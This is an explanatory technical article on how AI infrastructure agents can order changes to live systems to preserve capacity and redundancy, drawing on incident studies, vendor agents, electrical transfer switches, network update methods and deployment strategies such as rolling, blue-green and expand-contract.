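# Make-Before-Break Rules for AI Agents That Change Live Infrastructure

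## What infrastructure agents do and how redundancy works

Make-before-break is an engineering rule for changing a system while people are using it. Engineers put the replacement into service, check that it works, and only then remove the original. The term comes from electrical switches in which the new contact closes before the old one opens, so the current never stops. Operators of telephone networks, websites and cloud services follow the same rule whenever an interruption would cause significant problems.

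AI systems have begun to do some of those engineers' work. An infrastructure agent is an AI system that issues commands to change a running technical system, whether or not a human approves each step. Most current agents are built around a large language model. They restart programs, alter configurations, move work between machines and delete things. In each of these jobs, the order of the commands can determine whether customers notice.

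### One incident from alert to repair

Suppose an online shop runs four copies of its payment program at once, any of which can take any customer's payment. A load balancer spreads incoming requests among them. Every few seconds it also sends each copy a small test request, called a health check, and it stops routing customers to any copy that gives no answer or a wrong one.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a service can fail. A new release of the payment program keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to free some. Payments slow down, so the checkout service resends its requests. The extra traffic slows everything further, until response times miss the operator's target.

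The agent starts work when the monitoring software sends an alert, and by then customers may have been waiting for a while. In a demonstration Microsoft published in 2026, the alert rule ran once a minute on a five-minute window of health-check results.

Next the agent requests memory use, response times, logs and the list of recent releases. Each request is a tool call, meaning the surrounding software runs a command and passes the output back to the language model as text. The alert concerns checkout, but the problem started elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues warn that retries and queues can make an affected service look worse than the one where the trouble began. Memory started to climb in all four copies of the payment service soon after the new release, which suggests that the problem started there.

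Two commands now look reasonable. A restart would clear the memory and speed up payments for a while, but the fault would remain. A rollback, which returns the service to its earlier version, would remove the fault.

Suppose the agent chooses the rollback. It sends a request to the control plane, the software operators use to create, change and remove parts of a system. In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source control plane, the request edits the desired state, a written description of what should be running, such as four copies of the previous payment release. Programs called controllers keep comparing that description with what is running, and start or stop copies until the two match. Editing one line can therefore set off a long series of starts and stops that the agent did not order individually.

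The agent then reads the measurements again. Passing health checks is not enough, because Zhao and colleagues treat recovery as complete only once response times and the queues behind the service are back at acceptable levels. If recovery is incomplete, the agent repeats the cycle on a system that its own action has changed. A restart, for instance, erases the memory contents that would have shown what was filling the memory.

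Designers divide this cycle in different ways. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes four cooperating agents on a large cloud provider's network. The first takes in the incident, the second plans, the third executes, and the fourth verifies the result, watches for a relapse and triggers a rollback if its checks fail. Make-before-break mostly concerns the step from plan to execution, where the order of the commands is set.

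### Redundancy and N+1

Redundancy is the capacity or copies that operators keep beyond what the current load needs, so that a failure does not interrupt service. It is one of the main ways to achieve fault tolerance, which *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) defines as the ability to avoid service failures when faults occur.

At its busiest, the shop receives 900 payment requests a second, and one copy can handle 300. Three copies can carry the load, so N is 3, and the fourth copy makes the design N+1. With all four running, each handles 225 requests a second. If one crashes, the load balancer shares its work among the other three, which now run at their limit of 300, and customers notice nothing. If a second copy crashes before anyone has replaced the first, the remaining two can serve only 600 requests a second. The other 300 fail, and retries then add to the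 load.

N, the number of copies the shop needs, changes with the load. At 4 a.m. the shop may need only one copy, so an agent could remove two of the four and still leave a spare. The same command at noon on a sale day would cause an outage. The arithmetic also assumes that copies fail one at a time and for separate reasons, which isn't true of the leaky release because all four copies run it.

Before acting on a network device, Malik's system checks whether the network has enough redundancy to absorb the temporary loss of that device and whether other work in progress would compound the effect. If the possible damage exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and refers it to a human. The check on other work matters because two agents can each see the same spare copy and both decide to use it.

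All four of the shop's payment copies are active, meaning they serve customers all the time, and if one is lost, the rest take on its work. A standby copy receives no customer traffic until an operator or an automatic mechanism switches over to it, which is called failover. Databases often work this way, with one copy accepting changes and another following it. Failover takes time, and a standby that has sat idle for months may not work when customers need it, whereas every request tests an active copy.

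Backups protect against mistakes that live copies reproduce. A backup is a stored copy of the data from some past moment. If an agent accidentally deletes the customer table, a standby database that follows the main one will delete it too, usually within seconds, but last night's backup will still contain it. Backups don't provide redundancy, however, because a backup can't serve requests until someone restores it to a running system, which may take hours.

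### How often changes cause incidents

Many incidents in large services start with something that people wrote, configured or deployed. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty et al., 2022) examines 152 high-severity incidents at a cloud service with hundreds of millions of users. Satarin (2023), in a talk of the same name, identifies the service as Microsoft Teams and breaks down the causes. Code bugs caused 27.0% of the incidents, deployment errors 13.2% and configuration bugs 12.5%. The rest came from failures in other services that Teams depends on (16.4%), infrastructure problems (15.8%), database or network problems (10.5%) and authentication failures (4.6%).

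The share of incidents caused by changes could be higher or lower than 39.5%. In *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues emphasize the other 60%, which they attribute to infrastructure, deployment and service dependencies. A deployment is also a change, and adding deployment errors brings the share to 52.7%. But a code bug can go unnoticed for months, so some of the code incidents probably followed no recent change.

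The repairs are a better hint about timing. According to Satarin, engineers ended 22.4% of all incidents by rolling back, and 47% of those caused by configuration bugs. A rollback helps only when an earlier state worked, which suggests that many of the faulty configurations were new. The sample covers only one service, and the researchers left out about 35% of incidents because nobody had written a complete review of them.

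Newer studies don't repeat the same measurement. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers Microsoft services that run generative AI, where code bugs caused 21.5% of incidents. *Learning from Change* (2026) measures how often changes cause incidents. One company in a regulated industry completed about 175,000 changes to its production systems between November 2022 and October 2023. About 2.4% of them, or roughly eleven a day, triggered an incident in the top two of five priority levels. The researchers attributed an incident to a change only if the incident's ticket listed that change as the cause, so the true rate may be higher.

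At the human failure rate of 2.4%, an agent that made a thousand changes a week would cause about 24 serious incidents in that time. Nobody has shown how agents' failure rate compares with the human one, but their speed alone makes the safety of each change more important.

### Who runs infrastructure agents in 2026

Microsoft sells an infrastructure agent called Azure SRE Agent, which it opened to all customers in March 2026. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the company has used the agent internally on over 3,000 services and more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can run any operation that an engineer can run from Azure's command line, provided that it has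 the permissions.

A setting determines whether the agent asks before making a change. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an infrastructure change and an administrator approves or denies it, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, but new incident response plans, which govern how the agent handles particular kinds of alert, start in Autonomous mode. The agent's own setting applies only where a plan has none. An operator who keeps a plan's default therefore gets Autonomous mode even for production incidents, for which the same page recommends Review.

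The page's example of a proposed action is restarting a slow production app, with a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. This is a small-scale example of break-before-make, because the old process stops before the new one starts.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives its agent less freedom. The agent has been able to carry out operations at an operator's request since 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new* page. Read-only operations are on by default, but the customer must enable those that create or modify resources. AWS says that even then, the agent must present the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and a person must approve before anything runs. Some operations are blocked even if the operator approves them. These include changes to the agent's own permission limits, according to Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change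 operations*, a hands-on account from August 2026.

Microsoft and AWS are only examples. An agent can now work beyond its maker's own cloud. In November 2026, Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog announced a public preview of connections to AWS and Google Cloud, subject to the access and approvals the customer sets. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) describes most automated repair outside such products as still dependent on manual approval or narrow rules.

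The published production results come from the operators who built the agents. Malik, who works for Microsoft's Azure Networking group, reports that agents resolve over 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds but gives no incident counts. Microsoft's "up to 50%" is a maximum, and Microsoft does not separate incidents that needed a repair from alerts that needed none in its announcement.

Independent reviewers have found little evidence to compare with these numbers. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems based on language models and classed 14 as copilots, which advise a human, and six as investigators, which can only read. The other two could make changes, but the audit found no controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and harm for either of them. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, conclude from a separate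 body of work that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete for agents that change configurations. Widespread use is well documented, at least by vendors, but the published evidence does not yet show whether it makes services safer.

### Two routes to the same state

One of the shop's four payment copies runs on a machine that the operator wants to retire, so the agent has to replace it with a new copy elsewhere. The agent needs two commands, one to remove the old copy and one to create the new one, and it can issue them in either order.

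| Moment | Copies in service, removing first | Copies in service, adding first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 | 4 |
| While the new copy starts | 3 | 4 |
| Once the new copy passes its health check | 4 | 5 |
| At the end | 4 | 4 |

Both routes finish with the same four copies on the same machines. But the shop needs three copies at peak load, and removing first leaves it with exactly three until the new copy starts. If another copy crashes during that minute, a third of all payments fail. If the new copy never starts, perhaps because of a typo in its configuration, the shop has no spare until someone notices. Adding first means paying for a fifth copy for a short time, but if the new copy fails to start, the four already in service are unaffected.

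Both routes end in the desired state of four healthy copies, so a test that inspects only the final state will pass both. The design problem is making an agent reliably create replacements before removing old copies, even when removing the old copies first is quicker and would probably work.

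## The make-before-break rule

In the shop, a fifth payment copy can run beside the other four until the agent removes one, but overlap is often harder to arrange. Two power supplies can damage equipment if a switch joins them at the wrong moment. A new network route may need bandwidth that the old one still holds, and packets in transit can be routed partly by the old configuration and partly by the new one. Electrical and network engineers dealt with these problems long before AI agents ran infrastructure, and their solutions make it possible to state the rule exactly.

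### Transfer switches

A hospital with an emergency generator has a transfer switch, which connects the building to either the public supply or the generator. In the simplest design, called open transition, the switch disconnects one source before connecting the other. ASCO Power Technologies' *transition mode basics*, a manufacturer's guide, calls this sequence "break-before-make" and says the interruption lasts tens of milliseconds.

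A closed-transition switch connects the second source before it disconnects the first. The sources have to match because alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and sources that are out of step drive current into each other. According to the US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Closed Transition Automatic Transfer Switch* (2016), the switch compares the sources' voltage, frequency and phase, which is the point each has reached in its cycle. ASCO Power Technologies' *connecting closed transition transfer switches* gives one set of limits: 5% for voltage, 0.2 hertz for frequency and five degrees of the 360-degree cycle for phase. If the sources are within the limits, the switch joins them, normally for no more than 100 milliseconds, and then disconnects the original.

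If a switch sticks halfway, both sources stay connected. The NIH bulletin therefore calls for a timer, which staff cannot disable, to disconnect a source if the overlap lasts too long. It also calls for a circuit breaker that can disconnect the generator's line. Similarly, if an agent starts a replacement and then crashes, the old and new copies both keep running, and nothing is scheduled to remove either one.

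One advantage of closed transition, according to the bulletin, is that staff no longer hesitate to test the emergency supply, because a test no longer interrupts the building's power.

### Moving a network tunnel

Operators of large networks often send traffic along a chosen path, called a tunnel, and reserve bandwidth for it on every link. When a link needs repair or a better path appears, the operator has to move the tunnel while people are using it. *Extensions to RSVP for LSP Tunnels* (Awduche, 2001), the internet standard also known as RFC 3209, defines make-before-break as setting up the new tunnel and transferring the traffic before tearing down the old one.

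The router at the tunnel's entrance sends a request along the new path. The router at the far end replies, and each router on the path reserves bandwidth as the reply travels back through it. Meanwhile, the entrance router keeps renewing the old tunnel. Once the reply arrives, the entrance router moves the traffic to the new path and tears down the old tunnel.

Make-before-break can fail when the old and new paths share a link. Suppose the link carries 10 gigabits a second and the old tunnel has reserved 6. A separate reservation for the new tunnel would bring the total to 12, so the router would refuse it, even though the traffic will never need more than 6.

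RFC 3209 solves this with a shared reservation. Both tunnels carry the same session identifier, which marks them as versions of one tunnel, and each has its own path number. A router that recognizes the shared identifier keeps a single reservation of 6 for both. The same method works for a tunnel that needs to grow from 6 to 8. The request is for the full 8, but the router needs only 2 more, and if they aren't available, the original reservation stays in place.

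Sharing helps only on links that both paths use. *Zero Bandwidth Traffic Engineering* (2016), a post on the ipSpace networking blog, points out that the operator still reserves bandwidth twice wherever the paths diverge. This matters more when tunnels have already reserved much of the network's bandwidth. Cloud customers can hit a similar deadlock with quotas. If the shop's quota is four copies, the agent can't start a fifth, even though four will be enough after the change.

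### Changing every switch in a network

In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller sends every switch instructions for forwarding packets. These instructions take time to arrive, so the switches never all change at the same instant. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) shows how this can cause failures even if the old and new configurations are both correct.

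In their example, traffic enters through one switch, which passes it to one of three filters on the way to the internet. Students may use SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, but guests may not. At first, guest traffic goes through filter 1, which blocks SSH, and student traffic goes through filter 2, which allows everything. Then the load shifts, and the operator wants to send guest traffic through filter 2 and student traffic through filter 3.

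If the controller changes filter 2 first, it blocks the students' SSH. If it changes the entry switch first, the guests' SSH gets out through filter 2. The safe order is to send students to filter 3, wait for their last packets to leave filter 2, make filter 2 block SSH, and only then send the guests to filter 2. Some changes, such as swapping the roles of two filters, have no safe order.

The two-phase update works for any pair of configurations. The controller installs the new rules, marked with a new version number, alongside the old ones on the interior switches. No packet carries that number yet, so the new rules have no effect. Once all the new rules are in place, the controller configures the entry switches to stamp the new number on each arriving packet. Every packet then follows either the old rules all the way or the new rules all the way, which Reitblatt and colleagues call per-packet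 consistency. The controller deletes the old rules after the last packets with the old number have left.

Reitblatt and colleagues proved that if a property of the paths individual packets take holds in both the old and new configurations, it also holds throughout such an update. For instance, if neither configuration lets SSH traffic from guests leave the network, none leaves during the update. An operator can therefore check just the two configurations instead of the many states between them.

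That shortcut doesn't work for capacity, because the proof covers the path of each packet but not the amount of traffic on a link. The shop's two ways of getting from four copies to four copies had the same start and end states but different risks in between.

A two-phase update needs extra memory. At the peak of the update, a switch holds roughly twice as many rules as usual. In tests on simulated networks, a version that replaced only the affected paths cut the extra rules to between 9% and 66% for ordinary routing. It helped less with multicast, where one sender reaches many receivers and a small change can alter almost every path.

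### The four steps

These methods share a sequence of four steps: make, verify, shift the load and break.

| Step | Transfer switch | Network tunnel | Switch rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make | Start the generator | Request bandwidth on the new path | Install the new rules under a new version number |
| Verify | Compare voltage, frequency and phase | Wait for the reply from the far end | Confirm that every interior switch has the new rules |
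| Shift the load | Connect the generator | Send traffic into the new tunnel | Stamp arriving packets with the new number |
| Break | Disconnect the public supply | Tear down the old tunnel | Delete the old rules |

Before an agent creates a replacement, it needs a healthy system with room to run the original and the replacement at once. If one of the shop's four copies has already crashed, the spare is in use, and the agent should restore the crashed copy before starting a planned change. Other changes in progress may depend on the same spare. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Managing risks, benefits with closed transition transfer switches* recommends letting only one transfer switch operate at a time, because each shift of load can put the generator out of step with the public supply. Malik's agents check for work in progress on the network for a similar reason.

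A useful check runs in the environment where the replacement will work. A new copy of a payment service can pass every check in a test environment and still lack permission to reach the production database. The check must also cover what customers need, since a program can start normally and then reject every card. The reply in RFC 3209 is fairly weak by this standard, because it shows that the routers on the path accepted the reservation but not that packets get through. Operators often add a canary test, in which the replacement first handles a small share of real traffic.

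An agent can move the load once the replacement has passed its checks and has enough capacity for the expected demand. The original should still be able to take the load back. The agent can lose this fallback even while the original is still running, for example by converting a shared database to a format that only the new version can read.

Before the break, the agent must confirm that nothing still depends on the original, which is hard to do. Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the two-phase update does not specify how to detect that the last old packet has left, and so when to delete the old rules. With servers, the wait can be much longer, because a customer may be halfway through a large upload, or an accounting job may contact the old copy only once a month. The agent also has to check that the remaining units can carry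 the load without the original, because one of them may have failed since the change began.

### A condition on every moment

The four steps are a method, and the aim behind them is a condition on capacity. Let D(t) be the load at moment t. Let C(t) be the combined capacity of all units that are working and in service at that moment. A service-preserving change is one in which

C(t) ≥ D(t) at every moment t, from the first command until its last effect.

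In a redundancy-preserving change, this remains true after the loss of any one unit. The worst single loss is the largest unit, so if m(t) is that unit's capacity, the condition is

C(t) − m(t) ≥ D(t) at every moment t.

A replacement that has started but not yet passed its checks adds nothing to C(t). D(t) can also change during a rollout, so an agent that starts a long one at 4 a.m. needs a forecast of the morning load.

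At peak load, the shop needs three copies to maintain service and a fourth for redundancy. The table shows what happens when an agent replaces one copy.

| Copies before the change | Order | Fewest in service | Preserves service? | Preserves redundancy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Remove first | 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Add first | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Remove first | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Add first | 4 | Yes | Yes |
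| 5 | Remove first | 4 | Yes | Yes |

With five copies, the agent can remove one before adding another and still satisfy both conditions, so the order of the commands matters only when capacity is tight. Adding first keeps the service running when there are only three copies, but the shop has no spare to preserve.

Power grids have a legal version of the stronger condition, called the N−1 criterion. N is the number of elements in operation, and the grid has to manage with one fewer. (The shop's N+1 design would pass, although N means something different there.) The European Union's rules for transmission grids, available on EUR-Lex, require operators to simulate each failure on a "contingency list", which can include several simultaneous failures with one cause. After each simulated failure, the remaining lines, transformers and generators have to stay within their limits.

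A planned outage does not count as the failure that the grid must be able to survive. The operator must run its planning simulations with any line due for maintenance already out, and that reduced grid must survive a further failure. If a real failure then occurs, the operator must restore a normal state as soon as possible.

Even grid law does not require operators to meet the criterion at every moment. They are exempt during switching sequences and while they prepare and carry out a remedy. The switching exception is reasonable when the sequence is short, but the rule would offer little protection if an agent could count a 40-minute rollout as a switching sequence.

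### Four servers and fifty rollouts a day

Suppose the shop runs four copies of its payment service on four servers and needs three of them all day to meet demand. The agent has to replace all four, one after another, and each replacement takes ten minutes. Each server fails on average once every 1,000 hours.

If the agent removes first, the shop depends on three servers for 40 minutes, or two server-hours in total. The chance that one of them fails in that time is about 0.2%. A human team that did one rollout a month would have a shortfall about once every 40 years and might reasonably conclude that the method was safe. An agent that did 50 rollouts a day would cause one every ten days on average.

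Each shortfall would leave the shop without a third of the capacity it needs for five minutes on average, until the replacement then under way was in service. The shop would then have three working servers. If the agent removes the next one as planned without checking how many are working, it creates a second shortfall, which lasts the full ten minutes.

If the agent adds first, at least four servers are in service throughout, and a shortfall requires two failures. The chance that a particular server fails within 40 minutes is 1 in 1,500. Four servers form six possible pairs, so the chance that some pair fails is about 6 × (1/1,500)², or 1 in 375,000. At 50 rollouts a day, that is one shortfall in about 20 years. This estimate slightly overstates the risk, because someone might replace the first failed server before the rollout ends.

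Adding first carries the same risk as leaving four servers untouched for 40 minutes, so the rollout itself adds almost no risk. Removing first is 750 times riskier. These figures assume that servers fail independently. If one failure in a hundred also brought down a second server, the risk of adding first would be about eleven times higher.

### How spare capacity limits the size of each step

An agent with one spare server can replace one server at a time, while an agent with a complete second set can replace them all at once. Network researchers have worked out the corresponding relationship between spare capacity and how much can change at once for network links, where traffic can be moved in fractions.

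A two-phase update can overload a link even though each packet follows a valid path, because one stream of traffic may arrive before another has left. Hong and colleagues studied this problem in 2013 for SWAN, a system that manages traffic between data centers. *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (Foerster, Schmid and Vissicchio, 2016) summarizes their finding that if a fraction s of every link is free, the controller can complete the move without congestion in ⌈1/s⌉ − 1 steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

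Suppose each link has 10% of its capacity free, so traffic fills at most 90% of it both before and after the change. Moving everything in one step could briefly put the old and new traffic on the same link, for a total of up to 180%. The controller instead moves one ninth of every stream at a time. At the worst moment of a step, the arriving ninth is already on the link and the departing ninth has not yet left. The arriving traffic adds at most one ninth of 90%, or 10%, which fits in the free space. Nine steps are therefore enough, as given by the formula.

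With k equal steps, the arriving traffic takes up at most (1 − s)/k of a link, and this must not exceed the free share, s. Rearranging gives k ≥ 1/s − 1. Links with half their capacity free need one step, links with a third free need two, and links with 1% free need 99. If nothing is free, no finite k satisfies this condition.

SWAN's guarantee is service-preserving. During a step, the change can fill a link completely, using the spare capacity that would have absorbed a failure. To survive a failure during the change, an operator has to set aside additional capacity for it and calculate s from what remains.

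The formula also depends on splitting the traffic. Foerster and colleagues report that if streams cannot be split, even deciding whether a congestion-free sequence exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Operators can also tolerate a small, brief overload, even though it breaks the condition C(t) ≥ D(t). Switches hold excess packets in memory for a moment, so a small overload causes delay before it causes loss. Henzinger, Pourdamghani and colleagues (2022), in *The Augmentation-Speed Tradeoff for Consistent Network Updates*, prove that no link has to carry more than twice its capacity, whatever the order of the moves, because the old and new traffic each fit on their own. In their simulations on real network layouts, allowing a 10% overload cut update times by more than 32% on average.

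### When the original and the replacement cannot overlap

Sometimes the two units must not run together, or there is no space for both.

For example, if two power sources have equal voltage but are δ degrees out of phase, the voltage between them can reach 2 sin(δ/2) times the normal value, which is twice the normal value at 180 degrees. Consulting-Specifying Engineer gives the case of a 480-volt system with a ten-degree gap, where the difference can reach 82 volts and a 2.5-megawatt generator would then drive a surge of about 5,300 amps. Switches and breakers rated for 2,000 amps can take that for a cycle or two, but the surge might trip a 400-amp breaker and cut off the load.

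The best remedy is to synchronize the sources, which a synchronizer does by adjusting the generator's engine speed. Where that isn't practical, engineers use open transition and put a battery-backed supply in front of any equipment that can't tolerate the gap. The capacity condition still holds for that equipment because the battery carries the load during the gap. Some switches lengthen the gap on purpose so that the voltage left in motors can die away before the new source connects. Cummins, a generator manufacturer, describes a pause of half a second to three seconds.

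A database with a single writer is a harder case. Many databases allow only one copy to accept changes, because two copies could accept changes that conflict. If the shop has one umbrella left and two copies each accept an order for it, both customers receive a confirmation. Merging the records later can't fix this, because the shop can fill only one of the orders.

The old and new databases can still run side by side for most of the replacement. The agent starts the new database as a follower, lets it copy the existing data and checks that it keeps up with new changes. Only the permission to write has to follow break-before-make. The agent pauses new writes, waits until the follower has the last accepted write, withdraws the old database's permission and then grants permission to the new one. The pause may last seconds, whereas copying the data might take hours. The shop can queue incoming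 orders during the pause, so customers wait a little longer but don't see an error. If the agent used make-before-break here and granted the new permission before withdrawing the old one, both databases could accept writes at once, which the single-writer design is meant to prevent.

The remaining case is when there is no room to add capacity, such as when a rack holds four servers and has no space for a fifth. Since the condition compares capacity with demand, it can also be met by reducing demand. The shop's agent can wait until 4 a.m., when one copy is enough. A network operator can slow down traffic that isn't urgent, such as overnight copying between data centers, and use the bandwidth this frees.

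An agent can also divide the change into smaller pieces. Foerster and colleagues describe an incremental form of the two-phase update that handles a few destinations at a time, so each switch needs less spare memory, but the whole update takes longer. They also describe methods that need no extra memory because they replace rules in place, in a chosen order. In simulations on real network layouts, ordering alone could rarely complete an update. However, it could safely change many of the switches, and the controller could then use two versions of the rules on the rest.

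Some changes require an interruption because there is no spare capacity. If two streams that each fill a link must trade places, neither can move first. A third route could carry one stream temporarily while the other moves. Without one, the operator has to accept an interruption and can only choose when it happens.

### Failover, backups and transactions

Make-before-break applies to planned changes, when the original still works, whereas failover happens after the original is lost and no overlap is possible. A transfer switch handles both planned changes and failover. *UFC 3-520-01* (Unified Facilities Criteria, 2002), a US military standard for building design, notes that closed (make-before-break) transition is possible only while both sources are available. If the normal source fails, the switch must use open (break-before-make) transition. When the public supply returns, both sources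 are live again and the switch can go back without interrupting power.

An agent can blur this distinction by shutting down a healthy server and relying on failover to move the load. The service will probably survive, but the agent has turned a planned change into a failure and used up the redundancy meant to cover a real failure.

A backup adds nothing to C(t), but it lets the shop recover from data corruption, which the capacity condition doesn't cover. A replacement can pass its checks and carry the full load while slowly corrupting customers' records, and the shop will then need an older copy of the data.

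An atomic transaction is a group of changes that a system carries out either completely or not at all. Banks use transactions so that money never leaves one account without reaching another. But a transaction doesn't ensure that a service keeps enough capacity. An agent could replace the shop's list of four working copies with a list of four that have not yet started, all in one transaction, and every payment would fail. Reitblatt and colleagues describe a related problem in networks. Even if all the switches changed at the same instant, packets already in flight would follow the old rules for the first part of their journey and the new rules for the rest.

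Make-before-break also differs from a transaction in what happens after an interruption. A transaction that stops halfway must be rolled back. If an agent stops halfway through a make-before-break change to the payment service, the original is still running, perhaps with an unfinished replacement beside it, and the shop pays for the extra server until someone removes it.

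## Rolling, blue-green and canary deployment

Operators usually let a deployment tool issue the make, verify, shift and break commands. An infrastructure agent usually relies on the same tool, so it chooses which deployment method to request and with which settings. A rolling update replaces the copies of a service a few at a time. Blue-green deployment runs a complete new environment beside the old one, then moves the traffic to it. Canary deployment sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares its results with the old version's before increasing that share. Any of these methods can violate the capacity conditions if the settings are wrong.

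### Rolling updates

In Kubernetes, a rolling update starts when someone edits the description of a service's copies, for example to name a new release of the payment program. The controller then creates new copies and removes old ones within two limits. The maxSurge setting caps how many copies can run above the desired number, and maxUnavailable caps how far the number of available copies can fall below it. According to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, both default to 25%, and the controller rounds maxSurge up and maxUnavailable down.

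For a service with ten copies, the defaults therefore allow three extra copies and two unavailable ones.

| maxSurge | maxUnavailable | Fewest available | Most running | What the controller may do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Remove two |
| 3 (default) | 2 (default) | 8 | 13 | Remove two while adding new ones |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | Add one |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 | Add three |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Add a complete second set |

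Suppose nine copies can just carry the peak load, so that ten is an N+1 design. The settings in the first two rows can leave eight running, which is too few even if nothing fails. A maxUnavailable of 1 would leave nine, which is enough to preserve service but leaves no spare, so preserving redundancy requires a maxUnavailable of 0. Kubernetes doesn't allow maxSurge to be 0 as well, because the controller could then neither add a new copy nor remove an old one.

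The effect of the defaults also depends on the number of copies. A quarter of three copies is 0.75, which rounds down to zero, so the controller must have a new copy working before it removes an old one. A quarter of four is one, so the controller may take one of the shop's four payment copies out of service before any new copy works. A shop that grew from three copies to four would lose make-before-break without anyone changing a setting.

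In an example from Kubernetes' documentation, an operator running ten copies of a service with the default limits requests a new version that the cluster can't find. The controller removes two old copies and creates five new ones, none of which becomes ready. It then stops, because removing another old copy would exceed the limit on unavailable copies. The eight remaining old copies keep serving customers. After ten minutes, by default, Kubernetes reports that the rollout has stalled, but it doesn't return to the old version, so the service stays two copies short until a person or another program intervenes. If the limit on unavailable copies (maxUnavailable) had been 0, all ten old copies would have stayed in service.

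By default, the controller counts a new copy as available as soon as it passes its health check. The minReadySeconds setting makes the controller wait longer, and a copy that crashes during the wait doesn't count. A two-minute wait would catch a program that crashes on its first real payment, but not one that keeps running and rejects every card.

Going back to the old version takes time because it requires another rolling update. Kubernetes keeps descriptions of the last ten versions by default, but not running copies of them. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* notes that the old version must also be provisioned again on Amazon's container service.

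Operators can also control which copies change together. AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are meant to fail independently. Its stated rule for its own deployments is to change no more than one zone in a region at a time. If a release turns out to be bad, the other zones are still running the old one.

### Blue-green deployment

Blue-green deployment builds the entire replacement before it moves any customers. *Blue Green Deployment* (Fowler, 2010) describes two production environments that are as alike as possible. Blue serves the customers while the team installs and tests the new release on green. The team then switches the router to send all incoming requests to green, and blue sits idle. If something goes wrong, the team switches the router back to blue.

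The shop would run eight payment copies instead of four during the change. The router has four working copies behind it both before and after the switch, so the method preserves redundancy if green can carry the load, which it has never had to do. For example, a newly started program has an empty cache and may send the database many more queries than usual in its first few minutes. arc42, a software architecture project, therefore includes warming up the new environment as a step before the switch.

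The switch also exposes every customer to the new release at once. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running services, points out that the operator can then only compare the service before and after the switch, and that the measurements also change with time. After a Monday release, for example, the operator would be comparing a business day with a weekend. Google's remedy is to split traffic between the two environments and slowly increase green's share, which makes the change a canary deployment with the full-size blue environment as a fallback.

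Fowler adds that the switch uses the same basic mechanism as failover to a standby, so every release also tests disaster recovery.

Blue-green deployment requires a second environment, and most of the cost comes from keeping the old one after the switch. If the shop keeps four idle copies for a day, it pays for 96 copy-hours, but it can switch back in seconds. A rolling update that adds one copy at a time and takes 40 minutes uses less than one extra copy-hour. An agent might save money by shrinking the idle environment to a single copy, but it would have to enlarge that environment again before switching back.

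The team can delete the old environment once the new one has carried a full daily peak, no upload or scheduled job is still using the old one, and the team no longer expects to switch back. Fowler's teams instead keep the old environment and install the next release on it, so blue and green swap roles each time. The colors therefore don't show which environment is live, and Google's chapter starts with green serving the customers, while Fowler starts with blue. An agent told to delete blue should first check where the router is sending traffic.

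### Changing a database while people use it

In a blue-green deployment, both environments often share one database, and in a rolling update the old and new copies of the program always run side by side for a time. A database change therefore has to work with both versions at once. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?*, a guide from a maker of database tools, gives the example of renaming a column in one step. This works when there is no live traffic, but during a rolling update the old copies still query a column that no longer exists.

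Expand-and-contract applies make-before-break to the structure of the data. In Hodgson's (2023) example, the new version must replace a flag that has two values, published and unpublished, with three states. The shop could face the same problem if each order has a "paid" column, which is either yes or no, and the new version needs a "status" column that can be unpaid, paid or refunded.

1. The agent adds the "status" column and leaves "paid" alone. The old program ignores the new column.
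2. It deploys a version that writes to both columns but still reads "paid". It waits until every old copy has gone, because old copies write only to "paid".
3. It fills in "status" for the existing orders and checks that the two columns agree.
4. It deploys a version that reads "status" and still writes to both. If that version fails, the previous one can take over, because "paid" is up to date.
5. Once nothing reads "paid", the agent deploys a version that stops writing to it, and later removes the column.

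Prisma, another maker of database tools, says the data can sometimes move before the program changes. In the shop, the agent would then need a second pass to move orders that arrived between the two steps.

The "paid" column can't represent the value "refunded", so the shop shouldn't record any refunds in the new form until every copy that might have to take over can read them. Suppose it instead makes the whole change in one blue-green release. Green goes live at noon and marks 40 orders as refunded. At 12:30 the team finds an unrelated fault and switches back to blue. The router moves traffic within seconds and every copy of blue is healthy, but blue's program reads only the "paid" column, which green left at yes for those orders. Blue therefore ships goods to 40 customers who already have their money back.

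Separate databases don't solve this, because blue would have no record of anything customers did on green between noon and 12:30. Fowler calls these "missed transactions" and suggests sending each transaction to both environments, or running the new version in read-only mode for a while before it accepts changes.

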